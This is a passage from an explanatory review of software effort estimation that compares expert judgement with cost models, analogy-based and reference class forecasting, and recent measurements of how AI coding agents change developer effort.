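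Boehm replied that COCOMO's ratings of analysts and programmers already cover how well they work together. His strongest argument was that customers and managers can sway an expert's estimate more easily than one from a model whose inputs are on record, though Jørgensen called the objectivity of models a myth.

One of the 16 studies suggests how much the inputs can matter. A company's function-point estimates had a mean relative error of 10 per cent, compared with 58 per cent when the researcher followed the textbook method mechanically. The company's staff had probably improved the model's estimates by adjusting them, although the error may also have been low because the teams worked towards those estimates. Experts were more accurate in five of the eight studies where users had little or no room to adjust the inputs, so judgement hidden in the inputs doesn't explain why models in general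 fail to beat experts.

Boehm also valued models for sensitivity analysis, or changing one input to see how much the estimate changes. In COCOMO II, for example, rating the programmers' ability as low instead of normal raises the estimate by 15 per cent, and rating it as very low raises it by 34 per cent. A computer can try hundreds of combinations of ratings in seconds. Experts are far slower. Menzies and colleagues mention a study in which 40 experts attended three three-hour sessions, which took 48 working days of their combined time.

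Jørgensen had seen no evidence that such analyses are useful. He pointed out that predicting the effect of one change may require a better model than predicting the total does. A model can get the total right because its errors offset each other, but still be quite wrong about what weaker programmers would cost.

Boehm's evidence was a survey of 16 acquisition managers and 28 cost estimation professionals, who compared the value of models and human judgement on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning equal. The two groups gave models 3.6 and 3.8 for risk and sensitivity analysis, but only 2.5 and 3.05 for allocating project budgets. These ratings show that respondents preferred models for some purposes more than others, but not that the analyses were correct.

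### Does uncertainty narrow as a project goes on?

Boehm based his case for sensitivity analysis partly on the cone of uncertainty, a diagram of his subjective limits for how far off an estimate can be. These limits narrow as a project goes on. He published the diagram in 1981, and the software author Steve McConnell made it famous in 1996.

Over time people began to treat the diagram as data. According to Leanpub's *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a 1990 paper by Luiz Laranjeira described Boehm's ranges as "empirically validated", and McConnell then cited that paper as research. *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty* (2019), from McConnell's company Construx, still presents the ranges as errors found in skilled estimators' work.

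Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, compared the cone with records from Landmark Graphics, the software company where he worked. The records covered calendar time, not effort. He found that the range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout the projects.

Even a narrowing range wouldn't prove that managers had learned anything. Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) reanalyses 882 estimates from 121 completed Landmark projects and points out that arithmetic limits how low a late estimate can be. An estimate of the total can't be less than the time already spent, so

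$$\frac{\text{actual}}{\text{estimate}} \le \frac{1}{\text{share of the project completed}}$$

Halfway through a project, the actual duration can be at most twice the estimate, and at 80 per cent it can be at most 1.25 times the estimate.

Suppose a project takes ten months, and its manager always expects the remaining work to take half as long as it really will:

| Months spent | Months really left | Manager's estimate of months left | Estimated total | Actual total / estimated total |
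|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1.05 |

Each new estimate of the total is closer to the actual figure, even though the manager is as wrong about the remaining work as at the start. A client who wants to know whether estimates are improving should therefore look at the estimates of remaining work separately.

According to Leanpub, McConnell responded to the controversy over Little's article by insisting that the cone shows the best case. That makes the cone compatible with Little's data but very hard to disprove, since anyone whose uncertainty doesn't narrow may have estimated badly. Little's data have limits, as they come from one company and leave out cancelled projects. They don't contradict Boehm's point that early estimates can be far off. That problem affects models as well as experts, since the software's size is also a guess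 at that stage.

### When combining helps

Four of the 16 studies also combined experts' estimates with those of models. In two, by Kusters and colleagues and by Myrtveit and Stensrud, professionals saw the models' estimates before giving their final ones. Kitchenham and colleagues, and MacDonell and Shepperd, averaged the estimates instead. The studies measured error differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

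| Study | Experts alone | Best model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusters, 1990: average estimate for a project that took 8 person-months | 28.4 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Myrtveit and Stensrud, 1999: mean relative error | 243% | 127% | 126% or 136% |
| Kitchenham, 2002: mean relative error | 25% | 44% | 27% |
| MacDonell and Shepperd, 2003: total error in hours | 706 | 464 | 440 |

The combined estimates were about as accurate as the best single method each time. Combining estimates is useful when a company can't tell in advance which method will be best. MacDonell and Shepperd looked for a rule to predict this but didn't find one. But combining can't correct an error that all the methods share. In the study by Kusters and colleagues, every method gave at least three times the actual effort, and so did the combination.

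The professionals in Myrtveit and Stensrud's study thought that seeing a model's estimate had not helped them, although it had cut their average error by almost half. Companies that ask their developers whether a model is useful could therefore get the wrong answer.

Whether a simple average helps depends on how accurate the two methods are and how similar their errors are. Suppose the better method has a typical error of $a$, the worse one has a typical error of $b$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. If typical error means the square root of the mean squared error, then

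$$\text{mean squared error of the average} = \frac{a^2 + b^2 + 2\rho ab}{4}$$

The average beats the better method only if this is less than $a^2$. When the errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), that holds as long as the worse method's error is less than 1.73 times the better method's. The limit falls to 1.43 times with a correlation of 0.33, and to 1.05 times with a correlation of 0.9.

Ihsine and Ihsine reanalysed Kitchenham's 145 projects, comparing the estimates recorded at the time with those from three models: a formula based on size, the most similar projects, and a random forest, which averages many regression trees. The recorded estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.27, and the models' typical errors were about twice as large on the logarithmic scale. A plain average of all four methods was wrong by a factor of 1.58, so it was less accurate than the recorded estimates alone.

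When the researchers chose the weights from past errors, they gave the recorded estimate 90 per cent of the weight, and the combination was wrong by a factor of 1.28. This was no more accurate than the recorded estimate alone, and at most slightly less accurate.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because their only input was each project's function points and because the teams, as usual, had worked to the recorded estimates. Ihsine and Ihsine treat the recorded estimates as human estimates, but according to Jørgensen the company often averaged two or more methods, so some of the estimates already combined methods.

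### Machine-learning models

A machine-learning model such as a random forest can find patterns in past projects that a simple formula would miss. In *Neural Networks based Software Development Effort Estimation*, Boujida, Amazal and Idri cite a 2012 review by Wen and colleagues in which neural networks were the most accurate of eight machine-learning techniques. The networks' mean relative error averaged 37 per cent, and 64 per cent of their estimates were within 25 per cent of the actual effort.

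This looks very similar to the 36 per cent error of Jørgensen's better-informed experts, but the projects were different, and mean relative error favours low estimates. On projects that had a human estimate, Ihsine and Ihsine's random forest was clearly less accurate than the human. On their other three data sets, which had no human estimates, averaging the three models reduced the error by 1 to 9 per cent compared with the model that had looked best beforehand, a difference too small to rule out chance.

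Later research has done little to change the findings on experts versus models, because it mostly compares models with other models. *Software Effort Estimation Accuracy Prediction of Machine Learning Techniques* (2021) proposes combining algorithms with human experts as future work, because experts may have information about a project that the algorithms lack. Ihsine and Ihsine cite reviews from 2024 to 2026 that still report poor data and few tests in industry.

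*State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation* (2014) reports that nine out of ten surveyed companies still used human judgement, typically in a group meeting. Many of them may also have had too few finished projects to train a complicated model. Ihsine and Ihsine's four data sets range from 63 to 499 projects, and even on the largest, their best combination of models was typically wrong by a factor of about two.

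## Estimates drawn from comparable finished projects

A company can estimate the work in a new project by finding the few finished projects that most resemble it and seeing how much work those took, without fitting a formula to its past projects. Developers often do this informally. Martin Shepperd and Chris Schofield turned it into a procedure for computers in *Estimating software project effort using analogies* (1997) and reported that it did better than regression formulas on nine sets of projects. In later comparisons, each method has sometimes done better.

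Estimators can also use finished projects to correct an existing estimate. If similar projects usually took 20 per cent more effort than estimated, the new estimate is probably too low by about as much. This approach, called reference class forecasting, became known through transport projects, but its supporters also recommend it for IT.

### Finding the nearest projects

Shepperd and Schofield's procedure has four steps:

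1. Describe the new project and every finished one by features that people know before the work starts, such as the number of screens.
2. Rescale each feature so that the lowest value among the finished projects becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Without this step, a feature with values in the hundreds would swamp one with values below ten.
3. Calculate how far each finished project is from the new one.
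4. Take the nearest project, or average the effort of the nearest few.

The distance formula is the one for straight lines in geometry:

$$\text{rescaled value} = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min} \qquad\qquad \text{distance} = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}$$

Each $d$ is the difference between the two projects on one rescaled feature. For a feature without numbers, such as the type of business, $d$ is 0 if the projects match and 1 if they don't.

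Suppose a company has four finished projects and wants to estimate the effort for a new one with 40 screens, 2 connections to other systems and a team with 5 years of experience.

| Project | Screens | Connections | Experience (years) | Effort (hours) | Distance | Distance without experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 1 | 800 | 1.14 | 0.54 |
| B | 40 | 8 | 5 | 2,600 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
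| C | 48 | 2 | 1 | 1,500 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| D | 60 | 10 | 3 | 4,000 | 1.07 | 0.94 |

Project C has 8 more screens than the new project, which is 0.2 of the range from 20 to 60. It has the same number of connections, but its team had 4 years less experience, which is the whole range. Its distance is therefore

$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.02$$

Project B is the nearest, so the estimate is 2,600 hours. Averaging the nearest two, B and C, gives 2,050.

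If the company drops team experience from the list of features, C becomes the nearest project and the estimate falls to 1,500 hours. If the company averages the nearest two projects instead, these are now C and A, and the estimate falls to 1,150 hours. Both estimates drop by more than 40 per cent, although the new project has not changed.

The company can choose features by trying different combinations on its finished projects and keeping the one with the smallest error. Shepperd and Schofield's program, ANGEL, tried every combination. This gets slow, because 19 features allow 524,287 combinations. With few projects, some combinations will also fit well by luck. In his retrospective of the same title (2025), Shepperd warns that a test is unfair if the researcher used the test projects to choose the features.

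Rescaling can also go wrong when one project has far more screens than the rest. If the company finishes a project with 220 screens, the range grows from 40 screens to 200, and a difference of 20 screens shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. The number of screens then barely affects which projects count as similar.

The company can adjust the old project's effort for size before using it. Project C took about 31 hours per screen, so 40 screens would take 1,250 hours rather than 1,500. Shepperd cites a comparison in which simple adjustments, surprisingly, tended to do better than sophisticated ones. Without adjustment, the estimate can never exceed the effort spent on the largest finished project. In this example, that limit is 4,000 hours, even for a system with 500 screens.

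### The 1997 test and its later rivals

Shepperd and Schofield used nine data sets containing 275 projects. They estimated each project from the others in its set and compared the results with those of stepwise regression, which builds a formula by adding or removing one feature at a time. They excluded lines of code because nobody knows that number when a project starts. This made their test more realistic than Kemerer's, which had used the size of the finished programs.

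The nearest-project method did as well as or better than regression on all nine data sets. On two of the sets, the researchers added the projects gradually, in random order, to see how many the method needs. The errors started to settle at about ten projects.

The result is weaker than nine wins out of nine suggests. Shepperd and Schofield judged accuracy by mean relative error and PRED(25), although they knew that mean relative error treats high and low estimates differently. They used these measures because other researchers did, which Shepperd now calls "not a strong argument". The choice of measure can determine which method appears more accurate, as Shepperd and MacDonell found when they rechecked one of Shepperd's earlier comparisons.

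Shepperd also admits that he and Schofield preferred one outcome, which may have subconsciously influenced their choices, and that they reported their best results without showing how much the results varied. Nobody can now repeat the study exactly, because some of the data have disappeared and the original program, which ran on Windows 95, no longer works.

Two later reviews counted comparisons between the nearest-project method and regression. The first, from 2005, covered 20 papers, of which nine favoured the nearest-project method, seven favoured regression and four found no clear difference. The second, published ten years later, found 36 results in favour of the nearest-project method and four against. Because the second review counted each data set separately, a paper with nine data sets could count nine times, so the 36 results are not all independent.

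By contrast, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1998), in *An Assessment and Comparison of Common Software Cost Estimation Modeling Techniques*, found that estimates from comparable projects were clearly less accurate than those from regression. They used a database of business software projects from 26 Finnish companies. Six of the companies had supplied at least ten projects each, 119 in total, and the researchers estimated each company's projects from those of the other companies. The median relative error was 61 per cent with the most similar project, 57 per cent with the average of the two most similar, 44 per cent with regression and 39 per cent with a regression tree.

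The procedure was very similar to ANGEL's, so the data probably account for much of the difference. The companies varied a lot in productivity, and an estimate based on one or two old projects will be far off if one of those teams was unusually slow. A regression formula uses all the projects at once, so one unusual project affects the estimate less.

The researchers' measure of similarity may also have made the estimates less accurate. They gave ten features equal weight, so a project of a very different size could count as the most similar if it matched on the other nine. They used that project's effort as the estimate without adjusting for size. When they did adjust, the errors fell noticeably, but not enough to change their conclusion.

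The mean relative error was between 116 and 139 per cent for the nearest-project versions and between 52 and 57 per cent for the other methods. This measure exaggerated the gap because it favours low estimates. The regression formula and the tree tend to give lower estimates because they predict the effort of a typical project instead of the average effort. Their median errors were also lower, though, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole gap.

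One method is unlikely to be the most accurate for every set of projects. If effort rises steadily with size, a formula will describe the projects well, and a method that uses only the two nearest projects ignores useful data from the rest. If a company does two very different kinds of work, such as small websites and large payment systems, a single line fitted to both may describe neither well. The nearest-project method will then be more accurate, as long as the features it compares distinguish the two kinds of work.

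### Other companies' projects

Most companies have too few finished projects to choose from. Borrowing other companies' records would give them more, but the comparisons of experts with models suggest this is risky, because formulas built from local data did better than those with standard constants.

Briand and colleagues could test this because one bank had supplied 63 of the projects in the database. They estimated each of the bank's projects twice, once from the bank's other projects and once from other companies' projects. The table gives the median relative errors.

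| Method | From the bank's own projects | From other companies' projects |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 41% | 47% |
| Regression tree | 46% | 46% |
| Nearest project | 48% | 61% |
| Average of the nearest two | 47% | 56% |

None of the differences between the columns was statistically significant. But the nearest-project method's errors were 9 to 13 percentage points lower with the bank's own records, a difference a company would notice. With those records, the method was also about as accurate as the others, which fits the explanation that it is less accurate when projects vary a lot.

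The borrowed data were unusually good. All the companies used the same tool with the same definitions, and the database's managers checked each submission with the company that sent it. The projects also resembled the bank's in type and computer platform. A company that takes figures from a website or a competitor's brochure can't expect the same result.

Even with such good data, none of the methods was accurate enough to rely on. Only 14 to 29 per cent of the estimates for the bank, depending on the method, fell within 25 per cent of the actual effort. The range was the same for both sources of data. Briand and colleagues suspected that the standard features missed whatever mattered most at the bank, and advised companies to identify the factors that drive their own costs before collecting data.

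### Comparisons from memory

A developer who says "this is like the booking system we did last year" is also using a comparable project, but has chosen it from memory. The danger is that people remember only the projects they worked on, or the ones that went especially well or badly.

People may also fail to use what they remember. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who planned a textbook with a group of colleagues. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the one member with long experience of such books how long other groups had needed. The man couldn't recall any that had taken less than seven years, and about 40 per cent had never finished. He had known this all along, yet his own estimate had been in the same range as the others'. The group carried on anyway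 and finished eight years later.

Remembering one or two similar projects may not be enough for a good estimate. In *The outside view*, Collins cites a 2012 study of private equity investments by Lovallo and colleagues, in which forecasts based on a broad class of past deals did better than those based on a few deals the investor knew well. The study didn't cover software, but a developer who relies on two remembered projects has the same problem as a program that uses only the two closest matches.

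Written records help with both problems. Jørgensen lists using relevant historical data as one of the few well-documented ways to improve effort estimates, and notes that many companies still don't do it.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting corrects the developers' estimate, whereas the nearest-project method replaces it. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same kind, works out each one's overrun and sorts the overruns from lowest to highest. The client then decides how much risk of exceeding the budget to accept, and the forecaster raises the estimate by the matching overrun from the list. The arithmetic resembles Jørgensen and Sjøberg's way of building an effort range from past errors, but reference class forecasting produces a single figure and often uses projects from other organisations.

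Suppose ten similar projects had overruns of −10, 0, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 45, 80 and 150 per cent, and the developers estimate the new project at 2,000 hours.

| Accepted risk of an overrun | Overrun from the list | Raised estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% (halfway between the fifth and sixth) | 2,300 |
| 20% | 45% (the eighth) | 2,900 |
| 10% | 80% (the ninth) | 3,600 |

The 20 per cent risk given for a budget of 2,900 hours comes from the fact that eight of the ten projects went over by 45 per cent or less, but ten projects are too few for that precision. The new project could fall in any of eleven places in the sorted list of overruns, and three of those are above the eighth overrun, so the risk is 3 in 11, or 27 per cent. To get it below 20 per cent, the company would have to allow for an overrun almost as large as the ninth and budget close to 3,500 hours.

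The ten overruns average 33 per cent, so a company that runs many such projects would need about 2,660 hours for each.

Britain's transport department has used this method since 2004. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives the percentages by which planners should raise their estimates, including some for IT projects. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects wrote it using a database that incorporates Flyvbjerg's. The report suggests the median overrun as the low option and the 80th percentile as the high one. Planners should apply the percentage to an estimate that excludes contingency, or they will allow for the same risk twice.

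| IT projects | Median overrun | 80th percentile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide (5,303), at the final business case | 0% | 50% | 42% |
| Worldwide, at the earliest business case | 0% | 111% | 69% |
| UK (171), at the final business case | 0% | 30% | 9% |
| UK, at the earliest business case | 0% | 91% | 35% |

At the final business case, a client with a 10 million pound estimate who accepts a 20 per cent risk would budget 15 million pounds using the worldwide figures and 13 million using the British ones. Both sets of figures measure cost overruns, so applying them to hours assumes that effort overruns by the same proportion.

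The figures for the earliest stage deserve less trust than the others. For IT, railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings and trains alike, the 80th-percentile figure is exactly 61 percentage points higher at the earliest stage than at the final one. Separate measurements of such different projects would be unlikely to produce the same gap. The consultants apparently added one common allowance, and since their early-stage data came from 2,522 transport projects, that allowance may be a poor guide to software.

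### Tests of its accuracy

Most tests of reference class forecasting come from construction. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016), Batselier and Vanhoucke compared it with two common methods, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, on real projects. Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws random costs and durations for the parts of a project and adds them up. Earned value management forecasts the final cost from the progress and spending so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate of the three for both cost and time. According to the UK government report, the test covered 56 construction projects, and the best cost forecasts came from the narrowest class, projects from the same company.

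Other studies in that report were less favourable. For 420 Turkish buildings, the method was the most accurate at an early stage, but simple regression did better once the design was finished. A study of 65 projects at a chemical company concluded that the method suits only large projects that closely resemble each other. For infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, a model that used the causes of past overruns was more accurate than the method.

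The report also counts two studies of British offshore wind farms in the method's favour, because wind farms were more likely to stay within a higher budget and a longer schedule. But any increase would have that effect, however the planners chose it. A proper test has to check whether about 80 per cent of new projects stay within a budget meant to be enough for 80 per cent of them, and whether a smaller increase would have done as well. An Edinburgh tram line, which in 2004 became the first project to use the method, opened three years late, according to doc.surf's *Reference class forecasting*. But a single project can't settle the question, because even with perfect forecasts one project in five should exceed such a budget.

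For software, the closest evidence is an experiment by Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2016), in *Can the outside-view approach improve planning decisions in software development projects?*. Participants estimated how long various features would take to develop and recommended which ones to include in a project of fixed length. Some saw how long past work had taken, and some took the role of a consultant rather than a developer. Participants who saw the past times or played the consultant underestimated less and recommended fewer features, but neither change eliminated the problem. This was a planning exercise, so it can't show how accurate the method would be on finished IT projects.

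A more accurate percentile also wouldn't change the fact that a small share of IT projects causes most of the excess cost. If a client raises every budget by 50 per cent, the typical project gets that much more than it needs, and the team may well spend it. The client could keep the extra money in reserve without telling the team, but still couldn't know in advance which projects would need it.

### Which projects belong in the class

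The estimate depends on which projects the forecaster treats as similar, and the method provides no rule for choosing them. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"*, a post on a project management site, argues that this choice has received too little attention. Suppose a British hospital wants a new patient record system. The forecaster could compare it with British IT projects, hospital IT projects, replacements of old systems or all IT projects worldwide, and each class may give a different budget. Someone who wants the project approved has a reason to pick the class with the smallest overruns.

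One class of comparable projects can show a lower risk of cost overruns but a higher risk of delay than another. In the UK government figures, the 80th percentile for cost overruns is 30 per cent for British IT projects and 50 per cent for IT projects worldwide. For delays, it is 140 per cent for British projects and 58 per cent worldwide, although only 36 British projects had schedule data.

Statistical tests can help to decide whether to pool two groups, but their results are not always consistent. The consultants used four tests to compare cost overruns on British and foreign road projects. One showed no significant difference, while the other three showed a clear one. The consultants recommended the separate British class, partly because it held about 200 projects.

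Narrowing a class makes its projects more alike but leaves fewer of them. The UK government report treats 20 to 30 projects as enough and fewer than 20 as too few. By that standard, its own classes for British railways (18 projects) and British bridges and tunnels (6) are too small. Jørgensen says researchers have no good way to estimate very large software projects, partly because so little relevant experience exists.

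Forecasters who find too few close matches usually widen the class of projects they compare against. That works only if the added projects carry a similar risk. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared IT with 22 other project types and found that IT had a higher cost risk than any of them. A class that mixed software with roads and bridges would therefore make a software project look safer than it is.

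A less similar class of projects can still provide a minimum estimate of risk. A Swedish official had to work out how much nuclear power companies should pay towards dismantling their plants, which no country had yet done on that scale. His consultants had put the cost risk below that of ordinary roads and railways. He found this absurd, so he used Flyvbjerg's transport data as the minimum and planned to raise the payments as more became known. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that this became national policy. A software company could do the same with a new kind of product, though it would learn only that the risk is probably no lower than that of the comparison projects.

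Old projects can also be a poor basis for estimates after technology changes. The worldwide IT class contains projects from 2002 to 2017. Shepperd points out that the usual research data don't cover the estimation problems created by agile methods, mobile apps, cloud services and AI.

Suppose a new tool halves the work, and developers halve their estimates to match. The nearest-project method will predict twice the hours needed, because it copies the old hours. Reference class forecasting will still work, because the overrun as a percentage hasn't changed. But it fails if the developers misjudge the new tool, since the old overruns came from people who knew their tools. In ordinary times, overrun percentages can be fairly stable, as they were in Flyvbjerg's earlier data on IT projects.

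### Whether any project is unique

Project managers often reject comparisons because they consider their project unique. Flyvbjerg has long argued that they are nearly always wrong, and that the belief is harmful because it stops them from learning from other projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked managers of 219 IT projects at 34 organisations to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Usable cost data existed for 167 of the projects. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher. By their formula, projects rated 1 cost about 6 per cent less than estimated on average, and those rated 10 cost about 38 per cent more. The uncertainty is large, and the difference between these two averages could be anywhere from about 10 to 78 percentage points. The ratings had no significant connection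 with delays.

They also estimated the risk of an extreme overrun, of at least 76 per cent, as 1 per cent for projects rated 1 and 37 per cent for those rated 10. Both figures are predictions from a fitted curve, and the rounded coefficients they publish give about 30 per cent instead of 37. *The Uniqueness Trap*, an article for managers by the same team (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues), wrongly presents the 37 per cent as the share of projects rated 10 that had such an overrun.

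The researchers then looked for projects similar to the 59 that managers had rated 7 or higher for uniqueness. They found one for each in the same organisation or industry. Five of the 59 were bank projects to comply with new regulations, and every other bank in the same jurisdiction was working on a similar project. Another manager gave the top rating to the installation of a standard warehouse program in the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed it at nearly 1,000 other sites.

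This is good evidence that managers overlook useful precedents, but weaker evidence that the belief causes overruns. The managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended, and those whose projects had gone badly over budget may have been more inclined to call them exceptional. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that their analysis can't rule this out. They still think the belief comes first, because high ratings also went with shifting requirements and many design unknowns, which have little to do with hindsight. But those conditions could make a project both feel unusual and cost more. The researchers reply that none of them helped explain extreme overruns once the model included the rating. The article for managers leaves out most of these caveats and presents the bias as the cause of the overruns.

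The Czech manager also had a point, because he could find no local developers who had worked with the program, and that could easily have made the job slower than at the other sites. His chief information officer told him to fly to headquarters and talk to the company's experts, and promised to send him developers. The earlier projects were useful because they showed where to get help, even if their hours didn't apply to his site.

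For a project with no close match, Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest splitting it into parts and looking for precedents for each. A bank that is replacing its main system may never have done so, but other teams at the bank have moved data to a new system and know how long it takes to get a test environment. Their experience gives the estimator real figures for some of the work, but not for joining the parts together or for any part the estimator left out.

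A manager who bases an estimate on an exactly matching project at another company could still be wrong by a factor of two, as the four systems built for Simula showed.

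## Forecasts of effort when AI tools write the code

Records of finished projects help forecast new ones only while people work in much the same way. Many developers now leave most of the coding to agents, which are language models that plan a change, write the code and run the tests with little supervision. Few companies have long records of such work, so developers must judge how much time the tools save. When METR tested this judgement in early 2025, the developers expected AI to save them time, but it made them slower.

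### METR's first trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs they wanted to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. It paid the developers $150 an hour, and they reported how long each task took, which averaged about two hours. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

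| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The measured effect is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent more time, but even the lower end is far from what anyone forecast.

Plans based on these forecasts would have led to large overruns. If a developer correctly expects a task to take 100 minutes without AI, subtracting the developers' average forecast saving gives a plan of 76 minutes. With the measured slowdown, the task takes 119 minutes, an overrun of 57 per cent. The economists' forecast gives a plan of 61 minutes and an overrun of 95 per cent.

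The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks, but it lengthened them. They were much better at judging which tasks would take longest, even when they used AI. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

By the end, each developer had done eight or nine tasks with AI on average and had reported the time for each one, but they still believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time. They probably didn't notice the mistake because nobody does the same task twice. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI can't tell that it would have taken an hour and forty minutes without it.

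Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues also think the slowdown occurred partly because the projects were large and old and the developers already knew them very well.

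Some of the extra time may have gone into bigger solutions. The developers wrote 47 per cent more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. But those who said that AI had made their tasks grow slowed down less than the rest, so the researchers consider the evidence unclear.

METR measured the slowdown with the tools of early 2025, used by developers who hardly needed help with their own code, so it doesn't describe today's agents. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is more worrying for estimation, because most companies still rely on developers' judgement.

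### METR's second trial

METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the 47 newcomers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result is statistically clear, because both intervals include zero change.

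METR thinks its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a pay cut to 50 dollars an hour may also have put them off. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

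A trial of AI tools can leave out most of their benefit if developers hold back a few tasks that the tools would greatly shorten. Suppose a developer has nine 2-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one 20-hour task that it cuts to 2 hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47 per cent. If the developer holds back the long task, the trial shows no saving.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took, because developers often worked on something else while the agent was busy. If a developer supervises two agents for an hour, each task takes an hour of calendar time, but the two tasks together take only one person-hour of effort. A company that records an hour against each task will count the effort twice. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up, and set out to redesign the experiment.

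### Speed-ups in companies

Company data don't have this problem because nobody has to give up AI to be counted. But they usually measure how much code people produce, which is a weaker guide to the effort a given task takes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

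The company came close to doubling its output only in April 2026, ten months later. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. Adjusted for general trends at the company, it reached about 1.5 times the earlier level. If a developer's hours stay the same, each pull request takes about a third less time. The new pull requests were also larger on average, and at most a fifth of the gain came from people working more days.

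He and colleagues consider these results closer to an upper bound than an average, since the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on its use. The gain was larger in code the company had started since 2022 and barely present in its old code, which was much like the large, old projects in METR's first trial. An estimator who cut every forecast by a third would therefore be too optimistic about changes to old systems.

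Companies that develop AI may have gained more. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had at least doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with his calculation, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before.

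Epoch AI, a research organisation, studied the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models estimated these times from the finished code, so the estimates could be far from correct.

Writing code faster doesn't automatically reduce the effort needed to deliver a working function. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, they produced 30 per cent more lines of code and 23 per cent more pull requests. But the number of issues they resolved (pieces of work finished and put into use) did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. The issues didn't seem to get larger either, judging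 by how long a machine-learning model predicted each would take.

Chen and Stratton attribute this to code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

The number of engineers didn't change significantly either, and the data rule out a fall of more than 13.8 per cent. In the most favourable case for AI that the data allow, resolved issues rose by 12 per cent and the number of engineers fell by 13.8 per cent. If engineers worked the same hours as before, the effort per issue would then have fallen by only about 23 per cent. This is an average for whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, so teams that use agents heavily may have saved much more.

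Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern, in which large gains in writing code shrank before the software reached its users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, suppose both contribute equally to begin with. With $a$ and $h$ for the amounts of AI and human work relative to today, output is

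$$\text{output} = \left(\frac{a^{-3} + h^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the AI work while the human work stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26 per cent, because people still have to review and release the result.

The data from He and colleagues and from Chen and Stratton end in spring 2026, and more capable models have come out since. Developers almost certainly write code much faster with AI now than in METR's first trial. But estimators can't apply a single figure to every project, because the time saved depends on the age of the code, the developers' experience with the tools and how much of the work is checking.

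### Why old effort records lose value

AI speeds up writing code much more than checking it, and tasks differ in how much of each they need. A company therefore cannot correct its old records with a single multiplier, because AI reduces effort by a different proportion from task to task.

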